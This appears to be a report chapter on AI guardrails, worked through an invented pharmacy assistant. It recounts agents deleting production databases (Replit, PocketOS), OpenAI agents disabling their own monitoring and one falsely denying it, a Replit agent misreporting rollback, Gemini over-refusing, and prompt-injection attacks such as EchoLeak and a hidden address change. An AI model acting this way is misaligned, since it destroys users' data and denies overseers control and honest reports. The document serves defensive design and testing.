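Pressure from the user can also make a model fail sooner. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated patients talk to three models for up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a fixed path, the models first crossed a boundary at turn 9.21 on average, most often by promising that everything would certainly be fine. When the patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness, the average fell to 4.64 turns. A test of two or three messages would miss many of these failures. However, the simulated patients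 were told to find a weakness, so the study can't show how often real patients would find one.

Longer conversations can also make a model safer, because people reveal more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model acknowledged past suicidal thoughts only 27% of the time in its first reply, but the odds that it acknowledged a risk rose by 62% about every two turns. Kirgis and colleagues found that the two ChatGPT models they tested in the ordinary chat window suggested outside help about equally often over 20 turns. But GPT-4o suggested it most often at turn 4 and then less and less often, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the user's state worsened, a difference that an average over the whole conversation would hide. GPT-5 still flattered the user about once per turn.

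The problem persists in newer models. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 current chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied, or 24.9% when a system prompt told them that the user was a teenager and how to respond. These rates overstate the risk in a single conversation, because a failure in any version of a scenario counted as a failure for the whole scenario. The results also depend on simulated teenagers and on scoring by a language model.

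The comparisons within the study are more informative than the totals. With the prompt, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. An instruction seems to work better against a behaviour that can be named in the prompt than against a failure to recognise danger. When the teenager pushed back after a refusal, failures on medication advice rose by 9.7 percentage points without the prompt and 7.7 with it.

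A chatbot can recognise a danger and still respond badly. Among the nine chatbots whose reasoning was saved, 58% of replies failed when the chatbot noted a risk in its reasoning but didn't plan every necessary action, not much better than the 66% that failed when it missed the risk altogether. When it planned all the actions, 14% failed. A behaviour test should therefore check both whether the assistant notices a problem and what it does for the user.

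Real conversations are harder to obtain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm from chatbots. In 69 messages, they expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. These failures happened in real use, although people who report harm are not typical users.

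A deployer can't rely on the provider's test results alone. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT's own chat window as through the interface that other companies build on. When they tested GPT-5 through that interface in October 2025, good behaviours far outnumbered bad ones, but an earlier test in August had found roughly the reverse under the same model name. The invented pharmacy should therefore test its finished assistant and repeat the tests on a schedule, even when the provider has announced no change.

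Those tests should last as long as the pharmacy's longest real conversations and include customers who keep arguing. The pharmacy can also have the software repeat the assistant's instructions every ten messages, and offer a call with a pharmacist to anyone who is still asking about the same medicine after 30 messages.

### Gemini's images of people

An added instruction can itself cause harm, as Google discovered in February 2024. Image generators had tended to draw mostly white people for general requests, so Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. This worked as intended for requests such as "someone walking a dog", but Gemini also did it for historical images. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms.

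Google switched off Gemini's images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August with a newer image model, at first only for paying users.

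Testing the rule only on the requests it was meant to improve would have made it look like a success. Each new guardrail also needs to be tested on cases where it should do nothing. If the invented pharmacy tells its assistant to suggest speaking to a pharmacist whenever a customer mentions stopping a medicine, it should also test the assistant with a question from a customer who has finished her antibiotics and only wants to know where to return the empty bottle.

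## Limiting unintended damage by AI agents

Release tests reduce errors but never eliminate them, and the harm an error can do depends on what the system can do. If the invented pharmacy's assistant only answers questions, a wrong answer does no harm until a customer acts on it. If it can also cancel orders, a mistaken cancellation takes effect at once, and the customer may not find out until her tablets fail to arrive.

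An agent can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and the harm may reach people who have nothing to do with the system. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the example of a badly configured agent that checks prices so often it overwhelms another company's service. That company sees the traffic but has no quick way to find out who runs the agent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and take a step towards the user's goal that the user never approved, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in material the agent reads. Finally, the agent may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice.

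Overeager steps and misjudgements are unintended consequences, and Anthropic keeps a log of them. In one case, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to somebody else. The invented assistant makes much the same mistake when a customer asks it to stop "the old tablets".

Six controls limit the damage:

1. Give the agent only the access that its task needs.
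2. Keep test data separate from live data.
3. Make actions reversible.
4. Ask a person to approve the few actions that are not.
5. Check other risky actions automatically.
6. Keep a stop that the agent cannot alter.

### Access and separation

Restricting an AI agent's access limits the damage it can do, even if nobody notices its error. For example, an assistant that manages repeat orders doesn't need access to other customers' orders or the power to delete an account. It only needs to read and change the repeat orders of the customer who has logged in. If the ordering system rejects anything beyond that, an assistant that makes serious errors can damage only one customer's orders in each conversation.

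People are tempted to grant broad access because it saves time during setup, and agents can do the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and an automatic check caught the mismatch.

Separating test data from live data applies the same principle to development. Programmers usually try out changes on a copy, where a mistake does little harm. Two companies discovered that the copy does not protect the live data if an agent working on the copy can reach both.

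### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes another directive given to the agent, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

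Most of what outsiders know about the agent's behaviour comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that LatestLY reproduces that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database. The agent therefore had access that its task didn't require. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since nothing in these reports suggests that the software enforced it.

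The agent then said that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so people should check the backups themselves after an accident.

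Replit refunded Lemkin and began separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes because it still works when an agent ignores its instructions.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

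A similar accident happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, an AI coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy on 24 April when it ran into a login problem. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found a token (a key that lets software act on an account) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds.

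PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. The agent's written rules banned destructive commands that the user had not requested. Read literally, that ban covered only commands to Git, the tool that tracks changes to code, and the agent deleted the data without using Git.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour period now applies to both.

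Crane says every Railway token had full power, whereas Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, though the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the loss. However, Crane's complaint is partly justified, because none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list restricts the holder to one kind of action, such as changing web addresses.

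They also disagree about the backups. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the volume that the agent deleted. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Either way, the rental firms spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see.

### An undo period at the invented pharmacy

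Suppose the invented assistant wrongly cancels an order once in every 20,000 changes. With 100,000 changes a week, five cancellations go wrong. Now the pharmacy holds each cancellation for 48 hours, sends the customer a text message naming the medicine, and restores the order if she objects. If this catches 80% of the errors, one a week remains:

(100,000 ÷ 20,000) × (1 − 0.8) = 1

To get the same result from a better model, the provider would have to cut the error rate to one in 100,000.

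The 80% figure depends on customers reading the message in time. The pharmacy can make that more likely by ending the undo period when the next parcel is due to leave, instead of after a fixed 48 hours. A cancellation has no effect until then, so a customer whose next delivery is three weeks away can have three weeks to notice it, with almost no downside.

Some actions an AI agent takes can't be undone. A pharmacy, for example, can't recall a parcel delivered to the wrong house or undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. It can delay some irreversible actions for an hour so that somebody can object, and a person should approve the most dangerous ones before the agent takes them.

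### Approval fatigue

People who get too many approval requests soon stop reading them. By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 they accepted 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans, which suggests that people think harder about a decision they can understand. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

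Approving all 100,000 order changes at two minutes each would take the invented pharmacy's staff about 3,300 hours a week, or roughly 90 full-time jobs. Customers with several orders make 5,000 cancellations a week. If a pharmacist instead had to approve only those for medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly, and these were one in 20, she would have 250 to check, which would take just over eight hours.

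Her screen should take the name of the medicine and the date of the next parcel from the ordering system, not from the assistant's summary. The assistant must also be unable to give the approval. Crane suggests confirming destructive actions through a separate channel, such as a text message or email.

### Automatic checking in Claude Code

Anthropic's alternative to constant prompts is auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It works in four steps:

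1. Actions that only read information go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse.
2. A fast filter examines everything else and blocks when in doubt.
3. A slower check takes a second look at whatever the filter flagged and releases what seems harmless.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

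The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out so that a persuasive but wrong justification could not influence the decision.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

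In August 2026 Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. It had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

| Measure | Human approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught in the study | 13.6% | 89% |
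| Trend over a session | About 17% caught early on, about 5% after 50 prompts | No change |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue. The overall gap may be smaller in ordinary work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. Users in the real sessions chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if customers let its agents work longer without interruption.

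Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the study, because examining one important change is a different task from clicking through the fiftieth prompt of the day. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, where an error the classifier misses can do less damage.

With the error rates from Anthropic's first test, a check at the invented pharmacy would block about 400 harmless order changes a week and catch about four of the five wrong cancellations. Only about one block in 100 would be right, which is tolerable if a block only makes the assistant ask "Which tablets do you mean?" Together with the undo period, the check would leave about nine wrong cancellations a year (5 × 0.17 × 0.2 × 52). This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the check and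 the undo period fail independently. A customer who describes her tablets too vaguely for the check to catch the mistake may also fail to recognise their name in the text message.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Written rules did not stop the agent in either Lemkin's or Crane's case. A written instruction influences what a model tries to do, while an enforced limit blocks the action even if the model misreads or ignores the instruction. ITWeb quotes George Spafford of the research company Gartner as saying that company policies "cannot physically stop an agent from making a destructive error".

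Developers using Claude Code can write rules in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads and interprets. They can also set built-in controls, such as a "deny" rule that blocks a particular command before it runs. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of the written security rules had a matching control.

Yan's software picked out 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" or "must", and a language model classed 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages. By the strictest standard, a built-in control fully covered an estimated 4.4% of the rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The estimate was 14.3% under one practitioner's looser reading and 16.6% using the language model's labels.

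The 4.4% figure doesn't measure how often agents obey written rules. It also doesn't show that the other 95.6% lack protection, because developers may enforce those rules with their own software. Yan didn't check whether anyone had switched on the available controls. The search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files, and the missed rules may differ from the rest.

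The examples show why so few rules have a match. A developer can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" because it names an exact command. Enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires recognising a secret in the text. A rule to publish software only for a new release depends on circumstances that a list of commands can't express. The file doesn't indicate which of these rules Claude Code can enforce, so all three may look equally safe to the developer.

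Written rules are still worth having. Yan cites earlier research in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. The same research found that lists of forbidden commands are often fragile, so teams also have to test the limits they enforce.

The invented pharmacy can turn some of its instructions into limits. The ordering system can enforce "Ask a pharmacist before cancelling epilepsy medicine" by rejecting any such cancellation that lacks a code from the pharmacist's screen. "Never tell one family member about another's medicines" is harder to enforce because it depends on what an answer means, so the pharmacy can instead give the assistant only one person's record in each conversation.

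### OpenAI's agents that switched off monitoring

Monitoring software also needs protection from the agent it monitors. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened such software during routine internal work. This was a different kind of failure from the July attack on Hugging Face.

In the first case, on 3 October, an agent running the model GPT-6.1 Sol was instructed not to send messages during a search of Slack, a workplace chat service. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent treated this instruction as a reason to suppress alerts to the security team. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitor to make the program match a reference version. When the user asked about the monitor, the agent wrongly said it had not removed it.

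Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the monitor in the first case kept recording problems, but nobody received the alerts. Neither case got the severity rating that pages the security team immediately, and OpenAI's systems did not stop either run automatically. Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

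OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off. Help Net Security reports that the agent was still monitored, but the work it launched was not. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports instead that OpenAI was not monitoring the models involved because they were less capable. That is hard to believe of Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. TechRadar may have misapplied an earlier exemption for models at the level of GPT-6 Luna.

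OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company says this could be "benign" over-persistence in finishing a task or a specific tendency to evade this kind of monitoring. It plans to compare the models' behaviour on paired tests, rerun the agents from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity.

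The remedy depends on the answer. Clearer instructions may be enough for an overeager agent, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might find another way around it. The Astra agent's false answer is worrying, but it doesn't settle the question, because Replit's agent also gave a false answer about the rollback and nobody has established why.

OpenAI requires an automatic check, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and has now given it specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so this remedy is partly a more detailed written rule for another model. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work. This looks stronger because its systems would automatically terminate work that fell short, but agents must be unable to change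 the safety case or the software that terminates work.

Part of the difficulty in both cases was that a second agent did some of the work, and a requirement can weaken when one agent passes a job to another. The second agent also treats the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so a later check might not reveal that the user never asked for the action. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check each job at the handover.

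### A stop outside the agent's reach

A pharmacy that lets an AI assistant change orders should limit cancellations in the ordering system, where the assistant can't change the limit. Suppose the assistant averages about 600 order changes an hour, 60 of them normally cancellations, until a faulty update late on Friday makes it turn every change into a cancellation. If the ordering system refuses further cancellations from the assistant after 150 in an hour, the damage ends within about 15 minutes. If the pharmacy waits for staff to read the complaints on Monday morning, 60 hours later, the assistant will have cancelled about 36,000 orders.

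Once the assistant is stopped, pharmacy staff still have to deal with the first 150 orders. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a monitoring service it offers developers, warns that a successful request to pause an agent does not confirm that the agent has stopped or that anything has reversed its earlier actions. Staff should check the ordering system's own records and restore the orders before the undo period ends. They should also look for jobs that the stop interrupted halfway. For example, the assistant may have cancelled a customer's old blood-pressure tablets but not yet ordered the new ones.

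## Protecting honest users from planted instructions

Limits on what an agent can do also matter when an outsider deliberately causes its mistakes. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and an honest user's assistant follows them. This is abuse by the person who planted the text and an unintended consequence for the user, who asked for something ordinary.

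Suppose a customer of the invented pharmacy downloads a free medication chart from a website and fills it in. She uploads it and asks the assistant to update her repeat orders to match. Whoever made the chart has hidden a sentence in it telling the assistant to send her next parcel to a different address. The assistant updates her orders and changes the address, but its reply mentions only the orders.

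### Why guardrails aimed at the user miss it

The customer passes the identity check because the account is hers, and a filter that reads her message finds a normal request. The log records the new address under her name, so account monitoring might lead the pharmacy to suspend the victim's account. Because she expects her order to change, sending a code to her phone helps only if the text message states the new address.

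A model that resists dishonest users may still follow planted text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. When the attacker planted its instructions in material such as emails and files, it succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often.

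Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 has a similar mismatch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the model refused about 82.6% of malicious requests in computer-use tests, more than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. But on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, it resisted planted instructions less well than the larger models did. A deployer therefore needs a separate result for each kind of attack.

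### One stream of text

A language model receives the pharmacy's standing instructions, the customer's request and the contents of her chart as one stream of text, and predicts what should come next. A developer can label the chart as data, but the label is part of the same stream.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such internal separation, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

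The NCSC post therefore advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop them. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C also worries that companies now adding AI to most of their software could repeat a mistake made with databases. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them.

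A pharmacy has a further difficulty because genuine medical documents are full of instructions. The line "stop the old tablets" in a hospital letter records a doctor's decision, and the customer wants the assistant to act on it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. An outsider could make Copilot leak a company's internal data, including emails, spreadsheets and chats, by sending an employee an email that contained instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot also hid where the instructions had come from, so the employee couldn't trace what had happened.

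Microsoft took five months to repair the Copilot flaw. It attempted a fix in April but found more problems in May, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said this was very slow, partly because the flaw was so new that the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it. Aim waited for the full repair before publishing its findings on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything to get the repair.

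GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because victims would have had trouble noticing an attack that hid its source.

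Gruss blames the design of AI agents, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". His company sells protection against such attacks, so he benefits if the problem looks serious. But the NCSC, which has no commercial interest in the problem, gives much the same explanation.

### Success rates that developers published in 2026

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. The table gives developers' results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the Gray Swan results for Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers its browser tests. The Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

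| Model | Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | One attempt | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | In Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Planted instructions, averaged over all attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |

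Opus 5 did better than Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.0% compared with 8.5%, but the two companies' results are not exactly comparable. For an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts and OpenAI reported 27.0%. A difference of that size between test set-ups probably wouldn't explain the whole gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

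No attack worked in the browser test's 129 scenarios, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has solved the problem. If the scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Some of Gray Swan's attacks also worked against the same model.

An average can also understate the danger from a patient attacker. A 0.2% success rate might mean that each attack works once in 500 tries, or that one attack in 500 works nearly every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the reliable attack can put it in a chart that thousands of customers download.

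The result also depends on who is attacking. OpenAI had both human testers and its automated attacker, GPT-Red, attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in the same scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and the humans in 13%, so a model that withstands human testers may still be easy to attack. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra's 0.21% may overstate how well it resists an unfamiliar attacker.

Comparing companies over time is even harder. VentureBeat reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by about June 2026 and found that they used different tests and kinds of document. By September, OpenAI had dropped a test covering connected services because recent models had nearly perfect scores on it.

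Later releases seem to continue the improvement. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. Haiku 5.5 followed in October and largely matched Anthropic's biggest models against attackers who adapted their methods. On the Gray Swan benchmark, most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen.

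### Training and detection

Training is the easiest defence for a deployer, because the provider does the work. OpenAI has GPT-Red attack a model during training, and the model learns to ignore planted instructions while still finishing the user's task. If the training goes too far, the model may also ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as those in a letter from their doctor. Developers can help the model by marking which text is data. Microsoft found that this makes attacks harder, as David C notes, but it doesn't create a firm boundary.

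Detection adds a classifier that scans incoming text, checks the agent's actions, or does both. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and compared older models with and without added safeguards:

| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

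The earlier safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5. With the improved ones, Sonnet 4.5 did far better than Opus 4.5 without safeguards, so good detection mattered more in this test than the choice of model.

Detection wastes honest users' time when it blocks a harmless document. Suppose the invented pharmacy receives 20,000 uploads a week, of which 20 contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 19 planted documents a week, miss one, and flag about 200 harmless ones. The customers who uploaded the harmless ones would have to type in their medicines or wait for a pharmacist. Real error rates could be higher, because the detector has to distinguish planted instructions from a doctor's.

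Blocking particular phrases is a poor way to detect attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C suggests also watching for failed actions. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so a series of rejected address changes may reveal the attack before it works.

### Separating data from authority

Training and detection make a successful attack less likely, but they don't limit what the attacker can do if one succeeds. David C therefore puts more emphasis on ordinary software that restricts the system's actions. He recommends lowering a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. The maker of the medication chart has no right to change a customer's address, so the assistant shouldn't be able to change it while reading his chart,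 even though the customer uploaded it.

To steal data with planted text, an attacker needs the system to read the text, to have access to private data, and to have some way of sending that data out. If the system is designed so that no single component can do all three, planted text can't make a component leak the data. Copilot could do all three, which made EchoLeak possible.

The invented pharmacy could handle the uploaded chart like this:

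1. One component reads the chart. It can't see the customer's record, use the ordering system or connect to the internet.
2. It fills in a fixed form with the name of each medicine, the dose and whether to start or stop it.
3. Ordinary software checks the form. Medicine names must come from the pharmacy's own list and doses must be numbers, so no sentence from the chart can get through.
4. A second component, which never sees the chart, compares the form with the customer's orders and proposes changes.
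5. The ordering system shows her the changes, and she confirms them.

Even if the hidden sentence completely fools the first component, that component can't change the address, because the form has no field for one, and it has no private data to reveal. This protection works however clever the attack is, as long as the software enforces the separation. A shortcut can break the separation, for example if the assistant saves the chart's text in its notes and the second component reads them later.

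The cost is that the assistant can no longer do everything in one step. The pharmacy can choose which ability to remove for each task:

| Task | Private data | Untrusted text | Can send data or change orders | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy medicines from a chart | No | Yes | No | Her handwritten notes are not carried over |
| Compare a hospital letter with her record | Yes | Yes | No | She has to request any change herself |
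| Change an order | Yes | No | Yes | The assistant can't act directly on a letter |
| Look up a medicine on the web | No | Yes | Yes | The answer ignores her other medicines |

When the assistant compares a letter with a person's record, it should answer in plain text without web links, because a link can carry private data to whoever owns the address.

These restrictions are tolerable for a pharmacy with a few well-defined tasks, but much harder to accept in a general office assistant like Copilot, because people want it to answer a client's email using the company's files. A company could keep that function by having an employee read and send each reply, but the assistant would save less time, and the employee might stop checking carefully.

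Separation also doesn't ensure that the text is true. The maker of the chart could still get a wrong dose onto the form, just as he could by printing it openly. Only the customer's confirmation and the undo period protect against that.

Separation also doesn't stop the seller of fake remedies, who plants text in web pages so that the assistant will recommend his product. He doesn't need private data or a way to send anything out, because the bad advice is itself the harm. The pharmacy can restrict the assistant to official medicine leaflets and a short list of health sites, and have a pharmacist answer questions about products that those sources don't cover.

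## Testing whether the guardrails work

How to test a guardrail depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A sample of ordinary conversations is enough to check for faults in honest use. When testing for abuse, the best attempt matters more than the average one, because a single success can be enough to cause harm and the person who finds it can tell others.

### Counting faults in ordinary use

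Suppose pharmacists at the invented pharmacy check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing harmful. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The pharmacy can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. With 1,000,000 conversations a week, there could still be up to about 1,000 harmful ones.

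For other clean samples, meaning those with no failures, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that there are no more than ten harmful conversations a week, the pharmacy would need 300,000 clean trials, which would take 10,000 hours to read at two minutes each. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. A team that discards such a sample and draws new ones until it gets a clean one can't rely on the resulting bound.

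The pharmacists learn more from the same work if they check the kind of cancellation where the harm occurs. If they test 3,000 of the 5,000 weekly cancellations by customers with more than one repeat order and find no errors, they can expect at most about five wrong cancellations a week.

This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but test conversations written by a language model often do neither. If the team generates 3,000 messages from 30 templates, and the assistant treats every version of a template alike, the team has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound rises to almost 10%. A random sample can also miss a problem in a small group. If 5% of customers write in their second language, a sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them, and finding no failures among those 150 is compatible with a failure rate of 2% for that group.

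The people checking make mistakes too. If they notice only half of the harmful answers, the 0.1% bound becomes 0.2%. And the result applies only to the version they tested.

### Looking for the one attack that works

A short test can miss a weakness that abusers will later find. If each independent attempt works 1% of the time, a tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of finding nothing (0.99²⁰), but an abuser who makes 100 will probably succeed. With 200 abusive conversations a week, the invented pharmacy would have an 87% chance of at least one success in the first week after release (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

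Real attempts are seldom independent. Someone who keeps sending the same message may do no better on the hundredth try than on the first. Once someone posts a working trick on a forum, everyone who copies it may succeed immediately, and the old 1% figure no longer applies. So a red team should report its best attack, how long it took to find, and how reliably it works when others repeat it.

### How long safeguards hold out

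The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to get past them. The target is usually a universal jailbreak. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, makes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
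| One model, by subject | About 10 minutes for other harmful subjects | About 5 hours for a narrow set of biological requests |
| Recent models, by provider | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the source of a widely repeated claim. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI described the result as a 40-fold difference in expert effort for certain kinds of malicious request. This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models, and the red team had broken every model it had tried.

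Later results are mixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the lab's team had coaxed hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In February, AISI had announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of getting four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts, though other methods might still break them.

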